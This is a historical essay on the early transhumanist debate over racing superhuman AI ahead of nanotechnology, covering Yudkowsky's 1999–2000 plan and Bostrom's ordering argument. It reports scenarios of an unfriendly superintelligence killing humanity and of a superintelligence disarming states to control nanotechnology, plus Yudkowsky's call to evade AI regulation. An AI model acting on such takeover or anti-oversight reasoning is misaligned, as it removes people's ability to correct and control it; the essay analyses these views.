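# Racing one existential risk against another: the early transhumanist debate over faster technology

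## The question, the terms and the people who argued about it

Between about 1997 and 2010, a small circle of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, argued about the order in which dangerous technologies should arrive. They argued mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than any human and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of programmable machines to build objects with atomic precision. Many expected to live to see both, and thought that either could cause human extinction. Some concluded that AI had to come first, and soon, because a sufficiently intelligent machine could then deal with nanotechnology. Others thought that this plan only replaced one extinction risk with another.

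Suppose a donor in 2000 expects both AI and nanotechnology within a few decades. She can't stop either, but she has enough money to bring one of them forward by five years, and she is deciding whether to spend it on AI. If the AI turns out well, it may remove the danger from nanotechnology before that danger arrives, but if it turns out badly, it will kill everyone. Speeding it up also takes away five years in which people might have learned how to build it safely. Her decision therefore depends mostly on how likely nanotechnology is to kill everyone in the meantime, and on how much safer the AI would have been with those five extra years of work.

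People on all sides described such choices as a race, but they used the word for two different situations. In a race against a deadline, someone tries to finish one technology before another danger arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) meant this kind when he wrote that "we need to outrace nanotechnology" in *The Plan to Singularity*, his early plan to build AI before nanotechnology. In a race between rivals, several developers or states try to finish the same technology first. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) feared a race of this kind between states armed with nanotechnology.

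Arguments about a race between rivals often fail for a race against a deadline, and vice versa. A rival speeds up when they see you speeding up, but nanotechnology does not arrive sooner merely because an AI team works harder. A second competent AI team helps in a race against a deadline, but if the two teams are rivals, each has a reason to cut corners. If every AI laboratory in the world agreed to slow down, the agreement would end the race between them without changing the deadline.

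### Where the argument took place

Much of the debate took place on mailing lists. The others grew out of the Extropians list, which the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, launched in the 1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable copy of the archive, reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable members, among them Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and K. Eric Drexler, who originated molecular nanotechnology as the debaters understood it. The post's comments put the archive at about 256,000 messages, but these cover every subject the members discussed, and the threads about the Singularity could be very small. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the word "Singularity", the published selection contained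 fifteen posts by eight people, including Vinge. Hanson wrote four of the posts.

Some members grew impatient with talk. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a new list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". He recorded the standing complaints about the Extropians: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He offered membership to those with time, brains, influence or money, and was willing to relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. Members were to take philosophy and ethics back to the Extropians list, though they could briefly appeal to principle against a specific proposal. They were also not to discuss whether a given future was desirable in principle, so a general argument about whether to hurry would have had to happen elsewhere.

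One such place was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", which began in February 2000 according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's account from memory, the thinking was that most people cannot reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, so the most startling ideas needed a list of their own. The main subject was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to work across domains as people do. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one.

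Two organisations backed the lists. One was the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, which Drexler had founded (Foresight Institute, *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, 2004). It was the main meeting place for people who took molecular nanotechnology seriously. The other, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was founded in July 2000. Timelines names its founders as Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky, who was then twenty, and gives its stated mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

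The people concerned with nanotechnology and those concerned with AI overlapped to a fair extent. When the Singularity Institute obtained its tax exemption in 2001, Foresight's website carried the news in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an item from "Senior Associate" Yudkowsky that also reminded readers to come to the Singularity group at that weekend's Foresight Gathering. Bostrom presented an early version of his paper to a special-interest group at Foresight's gathering of April 2001, quite possibly the same weekend. He thanks Brian Atkins, Hanson and the nanotechnology writers Robert Freitas and Mark Gubrud for comments on it, and the computer scientist Bill Joy for discussions. He refers readers to Yudkowsky on the danger from badly designed AI. Hardly anyone outside these circles was working on these questions, and Bostrom complained that scholars had written more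 about the life-habits of the dung fly than about threats to humanity's survival.

### Molecular nanotechnology, grey goo and nanowar

Drexler brought molecular nanotechnology to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its central machine is the assembler, which Bostrom defines roughly as a device that can build a wide range of three-dimensional structures, with every atom in its intended place, from a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and a supply of energy. An assembler is itself such a structure, so a suitably programmed one could build another, and the two could then build two more. Thirty doublings would turn one machine into about a billion. This growth makes the idea attractive for manufacturing, but it is also why people fear it.

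The fear is that a self-copying machine could escape, or that someone could release it, and that it could live on what it finds. This is usually called "grey goo", but Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, preferred "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment worldwide. He quoted Drexler's original warning that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage, and that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

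What anyone can do about a release depends greatly on whether it is accidental or deliberate. Bostrom, who reserved the term "gray goo" for accidents, thought them the smaller worry because engineers have several ways to prevent them. They can avoid self-copying altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any copying error stops them working. These precautions would not stop someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom also judged that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, which Drexler called an "active shield". He therefore expected a period of vulnerability in which the weapon existed but the shield did not. Regulation would be difficult during that period because the work would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories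 that inspectors could find.

Another risk is nanowar, large-scale war fought with weapons that molecular nanotechnology makes possible. It could happen without anyone being careless or suicidal. Bostrom, relying on a paper by Gubrud, describes two kinds of instability that would be worse than with nuclear weapons. "Arms race instability" means that each side has an overriding incentive to build more weapons, and "crisis instability" means that each has an overriding incentive to strike first. Two evenly matched powers would arm until a crisis came, and then fight. A shield that stops a lone terrorist's replicators would not necessarily help. Yudkowsky saw nanowar as the real deadline for AI. He wanted a working AI before such a war could wipe out humanity, and ideally before it had killed a substantial fraction of it.

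### Superintelligence, seed AI and Friendly AI

A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. "Singularity" was a looser term. It sometimes meant the point beyond which prediction fails, but in the debate about haste it mostly meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and its consequences. The Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) defines it that way and lists several routes besides AI, including brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, and scanning a brain in detail and then emulating it on a computer. Yudkowsky's plan set a more demanding goal, defining the Singularity worth pursuing as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. Success under that definition includes the power to prevent catastrophe, which helps explain why the plan's supporters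 were in a hurry.

His chosen route was the seed AI, which starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself. Each redesign makes it somewhat better at the next one, and the process continues until the AI passes human ability.

An early message by Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, gives the crudest form of the reasoning for expecting fast progress, with numbers. He took the human brain to perform 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day 10^12. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or about seventeen doublings, which take some twenty-five years at eighteen months each. After that, the researchers who improve the computers are themselves computers. Each doubling still takes them eighteen months of thinking, but they think twice as fast after every doubling, so the calendar time runs 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months, which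 is how he reached a date of about 2025. The calculation works only if thinking speed is the only limit on progress and raw computing power is enough to produce a researcher. Yudkowsky called the arguments "totally implausible" in the same message, though he thought they erred in both directions.

In that message he also assumed that merely human intelligence would be long gone before nanotechnology became familiar, so the order he wanted would come about by itself. Three years later he treated it as something people had to bring about by a deadline.

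A fast-improving machine can rescue humanity only if it has the right goals. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, with a capital letter to distinguish it from one that is merely pleasant. The tax-exemption notice describes the field as "goal architectures for benevolence". An unfriendly AI lacks such goals, but it need not be hostile. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In his example, the programmers have mistakenly made a subgoal the machine's supreme goal. The machine does exactly what its goals require, and more intelligence would only make it better at doing so.

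### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom supplied the term "existential risk", which lets one compare these dangers. It means a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and existential risks are both global and beyond recovery. A world war with conventional weapons is global, but humanity could eventually recover from it, as it could from a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Humanity can't learn to handle existential risks by trial and error, because it could not recover from the first error.

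Two features of the definition matter for the debate over speed. First, risk is relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom counts that as a real existential risk although physics later showed it to be impossible. By the same standard, an expert who feels sure that grey goo cannot happen has to ask how sure he is. Second, extinction is only half of the definition. If humanity survives for a million years but never develops the technology to realise its potential, that is also an existential disaster, which Bostrom calls "technological arrest". Anyone who accepts this definition therefore cannot treat a permanent halt to technology as the safe option.

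Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He based this figure on his survey of particular dangers and some indirect philosophical arguments rather than on a calculation, and he attached no date to it. It covers every danger from engineered viruses to asteroids, so the donor cannot use it to decide which of her two technologies to fear more. His ranking of the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct is more relevant to her question. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth, but warned that he meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

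### The positions

Yudkowsky, in his plan of 1999 and 2000, argued that a seed AI should be finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to beat nanotechnology. "Time is valuable", he wrote in a passage that Atkins quoted on the Extropians list in September 2000. Bostrom thought that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting it early would help with the other risks. He drew this conclusion from his policy of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Opponents of haste argued that an AI is itself an existential risk and that hurrying makes an unfriendly one more likely, so winning such a race saves nobody. Joy, in an essay for *Wired* in 2000, argued for relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of technologies judged too dangerous to develop. Some people doubted the deadline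 because they thought molecular nanotechnology was further off, or less deadly, than the others supposed.

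## Yudkowsky's early plan to build AI before nanotechnology

The fullest case for hurrying is *The Plan to Singularity*, which covers topics from programming language design to the legal duties of a charity's board. Yudkowsky (2000) announced it to the Extropians list on New Year's Day in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. He had been making its central argument there for a year, since he was nineteen. His posts are blunter than the plan and include some numbers it lacks.

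Yudkowsky's target of 2010 was a deadline for beating nanotechnology, not the year he thought AI most likely to arrive. While starting work on the plan, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals".

His case has three premises. If nobody intervenes, a nanowar will destroy the world. AI is the only technology that could prevent this and that a determined group could speed up by enough years. Any kind of Singularity is better than none, so nobody should hold out for their preferred kind.

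### Why he expected a nanowar

In January 1999, Yudkowsky argued in *Re: Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that nanoweapons would be harder to deter than the nuclear weapons that went unused in the cold war. They would be far more destructive and better suited to a first strike, a state could develop them with less visible warning, and the side that used them would gain more. Mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would perish, would therefore stop working. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to nanotechnology might also attack first with the weapons it already had. For these destabilising factors, he cited Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security, now in the Foresight Institute's archive, and called it the only halfway sane analysis he had seen.

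Yudkowsky was answering Billy Brown, a list member who had pointed out that people at Foresight took grey goo seriously and were working on ways to avoid it. Yudkowsky conceded that an active shield might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but he thought that replicators built for war would always defeat it. In another post, *Re: Nanotech Arms Race*, he added that an attacker with nanotechnology could simply use nuclear weapons against the shield.

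In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) thought that if Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers, succeeded, the US government would confiscate the technology unless Zyvex could keep it secret until the company was strong enough to fight the government and win. He thought Zyvex was unlikely to manage this, since it didn't seem to have considered military applications at all. A government that held the technology would either use it to conquer the world or try to hide it. If the secret got out, somebody might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He expected the result to be a dictatorship or a nanowar.

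Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that beyond this outline he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos". He could find no account of the stages through which nanotechnology would pass, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. This gap is serious because the plan needs a war that kills everyone, while the destabilising factors make a good case only that a war is likely. He was also less sure of extinction than his summary suggests. In the summary, the unaltered future ends with nanotechnological weapons destroying the world. In the detailed passage, most of the Earth's population probably dies, and there is "a significant probability" that humanity dies out altogether.

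In March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Den Otter, 1999), a reply from a list member who opposed him at length, quotes the estimate. In the same passage, Yudkowsky said the most realistic year for a self-improving AI to become superhuman was 2020, while nanowar would come before 2015. On his most optimistic estimate, his own AI project would succeed in 2006, still three years after the earliest date for nanowar. He didn't say whether "making it" meant reaching a Singularity or also surviving one, and the difference is large because he thought a superintelligence might well turn out hostile.

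### CRNS dates and the ten-year gap

To decide which technologies were worth hurrying, Yudkowsky dated them in what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if work continued at the current pace and none of the other technologies on his list arrived first and sped it up. The date for AI, for instance, assumes that nobody has used nanotechnology to build faster computers, and the date for uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, assumes that nobody can use nanotechnology to scan a brain. He used the dates to measure how far off each technology was and did not expect them to be the actual years of arrival.

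| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 50% point at 2012, later moved to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| First contributions from people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading available everywhere | 2060 |

Yudkowsky started his nanotechnology estimate from a 1995 *Wired* article that quoted Drexler as predicting 2015. He interpolated between experts' guesses, adjusted for progress since then, and drew a curve that gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. He then moved the midpoint earlier because of reported breakthroughs and announcements of large investments. He called the other dates his best guesses and put off explaining where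 they came from.

Yudkowsky's date for uploading, 2040, was especially poorly sourced. In August 1999 he told den Otter that he had taken it from a document by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, but den Otter could not find it there. Yudkowsky checked and agreed that it was missing. Merkle had described a detailed wiring diagram of the brain, which Yudkowsky did not think would amount to an upload. He still seemed to remember an estimate of 2040 from somewhere, and he used that date in the plan.

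On these dates, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology, and uploading about thirty years after it. An AI project therefore had to bring AI forward by at least ten years, which explains the target of 2005 to 2010. He thought this was plausible, but considered it "basically impossible" to bring uploading forward by thirty years.

Den Otter, who wanted to become superhuman by uploading himself, thought it absurd that uploading would take another twenty-five years after nanotechnology if nanotechnology was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky answered that CRNS dates did not account for one technology speeding up another, and he gave a second set of estimates counted from the arrival of nanotechnology. Military "attack goo" would follow after three months, spaceships after six months, shields against accidental grey goo after a year, a working lunar colony after two years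 and uploading after four. Den Otter was therefore right that nanotechnology would bring uploading much closer. But if these estimates are even roughly correct, the weapons would exist for more than three and a half years before anyone could upload. The argument against waiting for uploading would then depend only on this order of events, not on the doubtful date of 2040.

### Why AI looked easier to hurry

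Yudkowsky thought that AI could gain ten years partly because it needed so little equipment. Uploading would take either a huge laboratory or nanotechnology. Surgery to enhance a living brain would take a complete hospital, brain-imaging machines and a laboratory to adapt equipment developed for treating epilepsy. But researchers could at least try to run an AI on a network of home computers. By January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) was saying in *Re: >H Re: transhuman-digest V1 #562* that an AI could run on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer.

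Yudkowsky was more worried about labour. He thought a real mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so people it did not pay would have to do most of the work. He wanted to publish the core design as open-source software, like Linux, and give companies a commercial reason to build on it. The first product would help programmers find bugs, and later versions would become part of the programming language itself. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that cut the cost of software could support a whole industry. He expected that industry to supply volunteers, new applications and computing power, and AI to improve as fast as the early Web had. He wanted to start with two full-time programmers, and thought that about $100,000 would get them started and $300,000 would ensure the project lasted at least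 three years.

There was little evidence that this would produce a mind by 2010. The main evidence was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done things in games and circuit design that no human had done. Yudkowsky regarded Eurisko as the only attempt anyone had made at a whole artificial mind. This reassured him because it meant there was no long record of failure to explain, but it also gave him almost no basis for estimating how long the work would take. He acknowledged that the plan depended on extraordinary brilliance, and he hoped the ideas he already had would be enough.

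For the next ten years, Yudkowsky preferred to speed up uses of AI that would help people adjust, such as educational software, over those that would raise productivity fast enough to cause mass unemployment.

Yudkowsky, who thought that delay could kill everyone, wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI development and evade the rules if those attempts succeeded. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He hoped that few people outside technology circles would take an interest until it was too late to interfere, but he doubted that their lack of interest would last. In October 1999, in *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) had imagined a test in July 2007 that would run on spare computing power donated from around the world. The Singularity Institute would announce it in "a lot of technobabble" without using the word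 "Singularity". By the time he published the plan, he had given up on running the final program across the Internet, mainly because it would have attracted protests and legislation, and wanted to rent supercomputers instead.

### Why he would accept any Singularity

Yudkowsky accepted that the AI itself could kill everyone. In July 1999, he put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%, saying one "might as well flip a coin", because he could find no account of their motives that fitted the evidence (Yudkowsky 1999, *Re: IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity*). He reasoned that if superintelligences were hungry for resources, those built by some older civilisation would have spread across the universe and consumed the Earth by now, and if they liked to help younger species, they would have sent robots, but neither had happened. In October, he put humanity's chance of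 surviving a Singularity somewhere between 10% and 60% (Yudkowsky 1999, *Re: >H: The next 100 months*).

Yudkowsky accepted these odds because he thought the alternative was worse. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a March reply to den Otter, Yudkowsky (1999) compared a "Power", the list's word for a superintelligence far beyond human understanding, with "ravenous goo". He argued that the Power might be benevolent, but the goo would certainly eat you. He put the chance of a world with neither as close to zero "as makes no difference". He also did not think that anyone could hold both technologies back for long, because profit and idealism were driving them forward and both would keep getting easier until one person could build either.

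Yudkowsky made the same kind of comparison with den Otter's plan to be among the first people to upload. His "extremely pessimistic" estimate of the chance that AIs would be benevolent was 10%, and his "extremely optimistic" estimate of den Otter's chance of being one of the first six uploads was 1%. Even with both estimates tilted towards den Otter's plan, AI gave him ten times better odds. Den Otter replied that there was no reason to count only six, since hundreds or thousands of people might upload at once. Yudkowsky also saw no reason to trust a former human more than an AI. He thought an upgraded human was more likely to go insane, because human minds were messy and not built to survive changes to their architecture.

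In the March post he concluded that one should create an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence". This follows if hurrying doesn't change the odds of benevolence. The chance of a good outcome is then the chance that AI arrives before nanowar, multiplied by the chance that the AI is benevolent. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 40% chance of arriving in time and a 50% chance of being benevolent, which gives a 20% chance of a good outcome. If an all-out effort raises the first figure to 60% and doesn't change the second, the chance of a good outcome rises to 30%. If the rush also makes the AI less likely to be benevolent, the gain shrinks, and it disappears once the chance of benevolence falls to a third.

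Yudkowsky did not think care would make much difference to the second figure. He wrote in October that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, "not because we mounted a heroic effort and overcame the resistance". On that view, extra years of work on an AI's motives would help very little, so little would be lost by hurrying. He later changed his mind. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, which is a stronger belief than the even odds he had given in 1999.

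He worried somewhat more about people misusing an AI. When Den Otter suggested that the military might build one first, Yudkowsky replied that perhaps he didn't worry about this enough, and that perhaps any technology able to save the world could blow it up "two years earlier". He hoped that an AI would go from below human intelligence to far above it so abruptly that nobody would ever have one that was both smart enough to be dangerous and dumb enough to control.

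The urgency of Yudkowsky's plan came from nanotechnology, but some of what he and others wrote in favour of the Singularity didn't depend on a deadline. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, another post in the archive, argues that some generation will have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, so there is no point in putting it off. In October, Yudkowsky likewise wrote that one generation had to be the last. But even if the choice is inevitable, that is no reason to face it in 2005 rather than 2050, and a later generation might know more.

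### His own example of choosing between actions

In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky set out a method for such decisions, which he called "navigation". Someone choosing between actions lists the possible futures, gives each a value, and estimates how likely each is under each action. To find the value of an action, they multiply each future's value by its probability under that action and add up the results. In his example, action A1 has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity. For action A2, the chances are 20% and 45%.

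He did not say which was better, and the answer depends on how bad a nanowar is. Let *S* be the value of a Singularity and *L* the loss from a nanowar, and count every other future as zero. Then:

- A1 is worth 0.50*S* − 0.30*L*
- A2 is worth 0.45*S* − 0.20*L*

A2 lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of a nanowar by ten. It is therefore the better action whenever 0.10*L* is greater than 0.05*S*, that is, whenever the loss from a nanowar is more than half the value of a Singularity. Anyone who thinks extinction is about as bad as a Singularity is good should choose A2.

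The "other futures" affect whether A1 or A2 is better. They make up 20% of the outcomes under A1 and 35% under A2. Presumably neither event has happened yet in these worlds, so a Singularity may still come later. Suppose a nanowar is worth nothing and each of these worlds has some chance of eventually reaching an equally good Singularity. A2 is better if that chance is more than one in three, because the extra 15 percentage points of surviving worlds then make up for the 5 points of Singularity lost.

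So the method can recommend a slower course if it leaves more people alive to try again. Yudkowsky favours speed because he believes the "other futures" hardly exist. In his words, life as we know it is "meta-unstable", and it ends "either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". If those are the only two endings, anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount, so an action such as A2, which makes both less likely, is impossible.

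He wrote that he had never used the arithmetic, and that it was enough to get the relative quantities right to within a factor of ten. He considered navigation the wrong tool for any decision where a small change in the assumptions would change the advice. By that standard, navigation could settle the choice between A1 and A2 only for someone who put the loss from nanowar well above or well below half the value of a Singularity.

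### Why he opposed sabotage

Yudkowsky argued that people who would rather reach the Singularity by uploading than by AI should not sabotage AI projects to get there first. He granted for the sake of argument that minds which began as humans might turn out nicer, but he thought fighting among the groups that wanted a Singularity would make both routes less likely and nanowar more likely.

Den Otter had joked that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI wouldn't be all that hard. Yudkowsky replied that one bullet would do it, but would only delay AI by a few years. He compared the idea to steering a car by shooting out its tires. When den Otter said that this would at least slow the car down, Yudkowsky agreed, but asked whether it mattered to either of them if a given outcome came in ten years or in twenty. He argued that what mattered was which outcome came, and that delay would raise the chance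 of planetary destruction far more than it would help uploading. He added that the bullet would also kill someone who was studying how to enhance human intelligence and how AIs might be motivated.

These arguments give people who want some other Singularity reasons not to interfere with AI. They don't obviously give Yudkowsky a reason not to interfere with nanotechnology, which he expected to destroy the world. Den Otter noticed this and told him the race was too important for good sportsmanship. Yudkowsky answered that it might be too important to do without it. If he assassinated his own role model (presumably Drexler, since he hoped to become "the Drexler of transhuman AI"), he would anger everyone who could have helped him and invite retaliation against AI researchers. He would also remove the one person wary and influential enough to limit the damage if something went wrong. He could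 not stop nanotechnology, only keep it out of the hands of people he could influence, and he thought those people were probably "the best of all evils". These are good reasons not to attack careful researchers, but they don't rule out slowing the whole field by agreement or law. He answered that nobody could hold either technology back indefinitely, but that doesn't settle whether a ten-year delay was possible.

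### What he would do if nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline increasingly looked like 2005, which he called "damned tenuous". He therefore made plans in case he lost the race.

The first priority would be to keep some part of the human species alive, most likely in a survival station in space. The station would have to sustain life indefinitely and hold people who could multiply into a society of reasonable size. It would also have to be out of the line of fire and in place before military nanotechnology existed. Saving the six billion people on Earth, Yudkowsky included, would come second in dividing the project's resources. He reasoned that if intelligence survived anywhere in the solar system, somebody would eventually write an AI.

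Five months earlier, he had estimated that attack goo would follow the first nanotechnology by three months and spaceships by six. On those estimates the stations would probably come too late, since the weapons would arrive three months before the spaceships and the stations would still have to be built. He therefore wanted people to do as much of the design as possible in advance. In the short term, he thought the project might fund a paper on what a station would require. He had been more dismissive in March 1999, when he told den Otter that den Otter's idea of escaping to Mars had a probability of "effectively zero".

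The stations also fit awkwardly with the rest of the plan. If a few thousand survivors would eventually reach a Singularity, a nanowar that spared them would be horrific but would not prevent one. Yudkowsky counted billions of deaths as at least a partial failure, and reserved "failure" in the full sense for an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. Improving the stations' chances would therefore weaken the argument that humanity must accept whatever AI it could get by 2010. He could correctly reply that the stations were unlikely to succeed on his timeline.

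He put more faith in designing a seed AI in advance to run on the very fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. In a March 2000 post, Yudkowsky (2000) wished a correspondent luck in preventing a full-scale nanowar, called the task hopeless in the long run, and asked for a delay of at least a couple of years after such computers appeared. Another possibility was to attach tiny devices to the neurons of a living brain to create a person intelligent enough to deal with the crisis. But machines able to work inside the body were much harder to build than weapons for the open air, so the weapons would probably arrive first.

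Yudkowsky treated nuclear war as a separate case because he doubted that it would wipe out humanity. It might set civilisation back ten to fifty years, after which people would face the same race between AI and nanotechnology. The only way he saw to improve the odds the second time was to store what researchers had learned about AI and computing hardware somewhere likely to survive, and he suggested Australia.

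### What he withdrew after July 2000

Much of the plan was soon obsolete, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note he added after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not intend to develop its AI as open-source software. A private research team would design a seed AI in three stages, which replaced the entire earlier technological timeline. Most of the sections on how to set up an institute were also obsolete, since one now existed.

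He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources to build. The old strategy would remain a fallback if the problem proved harder than expected. The note therefore dealt with how to build the AI and who should do it. He did not list the nanotechnology deadline, the CRNS dates or the argument against being picky as obsolete, and all three were still in the version he last modified in April 2001.

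## Bostrom's argument for getting superintelligence first

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom concluded that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, but his argument did not depend on a deadline. He reasoned that a superintelligence would do a lot to reduce the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence. He gave no dates for either technology, and his reasoning would apply just as well if both were a century away.

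### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Bostrom thought people probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some independent power would develop it. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps which arrives first. Differential technological development means using that influence to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

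In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostic tests while delaying work on biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers could attack. A development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, though it may still help against natural dangers. Bostrom made an exception for neutral work by countries "we identify as responsible", because it would increase their lead over potential enemies. The exception fits badly with his fear of arms races, since each side in an arms race usually thinks it is the responsible one.

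He also described a scenario in which nanotechnology came first. A leading laboratory builds a general assembler when designs for dangerous replicators are already on the Internet and other laboratories are close behind. Bostrom thought the only option would be to restrict the uses of assemblers and monitor them thoroughly until reliable countermeasures were ready. If persuasion failed, other countries would have to force unwilling nations to join, with a pre-emptive strike as the last resort. A world that already had a friendly superintelligence might avoid all this.

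Differential technological development gives conflicting advice about superintelligence, which should be slowed down because it could kill everyone and sped up because it could reduce many other risks. Bostrom also wanted people to pursue intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance, which could make people smarter or make regulations easier to enforce. These have dangers too, but none was on his list of things that might suddenly wipe out humanity. He needed a further argument to include superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying.

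### The ordering argument

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gave two ways an early superintelligence would help with other risks. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, more explicitly compared developing superintelligence before nanotechnology with developing it afterward. He argued that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will probably have to take "the gamble of superintelligence". If superintelligence comes first, people may avoid the risk of war or terrorism with nanotechnology, along with many other risks. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive it without the help of superintelligence, and then survive superintelligence as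 well. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

The two papers differ on how a superintelligence would protect people. The 2002 argument is mainly that it would shorten the period of vulnerability. Suppose that, at the human pace of research, a shield takes ten years longer to build than the first destructive replicator, and that each of those years carries a 3% chance of extinction. The risk over the decade is about 26%. If a superintelligence makes research ten times faster, the period shrinks to one year and the risk to 3%. But this assumes that each year is as dangerous as before. If attackers also get ten times as much done in a year, most of the benefit disappears.

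In 2003, Bostrom credited superintelligence with much greater abilities. He expected it to quickly develop mature molecular manufacturing, and with it weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". There might then be no period of vulnerability, because the superintelligence would have the technology before any state did. Getting superintelligence first would therefore probably bring nanotechnology sooner, but the hope is that the superintelligence would control it and could stop people from misusing it.

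### The arithmetic behind it

Bostrom gave no formula or figures, but the comparison is easy to write down. Let *a* be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential disaster when it arrives, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does so if people face it alone. Let *n′* be the risk from nanotechnology that remains once a superintelligence is there to help. Humanity has to survive both, so its chances are:

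- superintelligence first: (1 − *a*)(1 − *n′*)
- nanotechnology first: (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose *a* is 0.2, *n* is 0.3 and *n′* is zero. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

The term (1 − *a*) appears in both lines, so the size of *a* doesn't affect which order is better. Superintelligence should come first whenever *n′* is smaller than *n*. Even if *a* were 0.9, the chance of survival would be 10% with superintelligence first and 7% with nanotechnology first, so someone who was nearly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone should still want it first. This counterintuitive result follows from the premise that humanity has to face the risk from superintelligence in either order, so facing nanotechnology first only adds to the danger.

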